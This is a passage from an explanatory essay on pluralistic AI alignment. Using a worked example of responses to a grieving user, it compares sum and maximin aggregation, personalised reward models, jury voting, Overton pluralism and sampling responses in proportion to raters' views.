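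Pardeshi and colleagues also take the utility lists as known, and name estimated utilities as a problem for future work. The problem affects the weights in particular because, as with the panel that ranked policies by fairness, the choices can't be used to separate a person's weight from the unit of that person's utilities unless $p$ is 0. Even a perfect fit would only describe what the decision maker does, without showing whether to copy it.

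### Giving different people different responses

So far, all these rules have chosen one response for everyone. If each rater instead gets their own favourite, raters 1 and 2 receive A, rater 3 receives B, and the utilities are 9, 8 and 5. The total of 22 is higher than any single response gives, and the lowest utility equals the highest minimum that a single response can give. The sum, maximin and every other rule in the table rank this plan first, since no rater could get anything better. Choosing each rater's favourite also requires no comparisons between raters, so unknown offsets and scale factors don't affect the choice.

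Personal reward models can increasingly be fitted with little data from each user. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) shares reward features between users, much as *SharedRep-RLHF* does between groups, so each user needs only a few weights. Earlier work that Freedman cites found that as few as ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new user's weights.

But a rater's utility can depend on what other people receive. Rater 3 might give A a low score because they believe AI systems shouldn't discuss faith with anyone. If rater 3 loses two points for each other person who gets A, the personalised plan is worth (9, 8, 1), the same as writing A for everybody. The sum rule then prefers it to B and maximin prefers B, as before. One could disregard rater 3's preferences about what strangers read, which seems right for a message of condolence but is much less convincing when the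 response helps a user harass a neighbour or spread a false rumour, because the people harmed aren't in the conversation and have no personal model to protect them.

Some decisions also have only one outcome. Freedman's examples include moderating an online community, writing a consensus statement and allocating donated organs or food. Freedman proposes using personal reward models as a jury that ranks several candidate responses and picks one by vote. In simulations, the voting rule and the make-up of the jury could both change the result substantially. Personal models give the developer better information about each juror, but the developer still has to combine the jurors' views.

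Even in private conversations, the model needs a shared default. It has no data on a new user, and the grieving user needs a reply before the model has ten comparisons to learn from. A question about which kind of reply the user wants could help, though someone in distress may not welcome it. The developer also has to set a single limit for all users on how far they may move the model from its default.

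Showing several answers together avoids having to guess. Freedman calls this approach Overton pluralism, a term from earlier work by Taylor Sorensen and others, and it aims to cover the range of reasonable views. Suppose the model offers both A and B, each reader uses the one they prefer, and the extra reading lowers everyone's utility by one point. The utilities are then 8, 7 and 4. Under the sum rule, this ranks above A, by 19 to 18, but under maximin B alone is still best, because rater 3 has to read past a reply about faith to reach the useful one. The developer must also decide which views count as reasonable and which comes first, and a reply that covers ten of them would help nobody.

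The model can also sample, writing A some of the time and B the rest, as it would under population-proportional alignment. Sorensen and colleagues call the broader aim distributional pluralism. Sampling suits a user who wants to know what people in general might say, but it is a less satisfactory way to settle a disagreement. If the model writes A two-thirds of the time and B otherwise, the raters' expected utilities are 7.67, 7 and 2.33. This mix is worse than A under the sum rule and worse than B under maximin. A grieving user who writes once gets a single sample, and whoever set the odds has already decided how much rater 3's objection counts.
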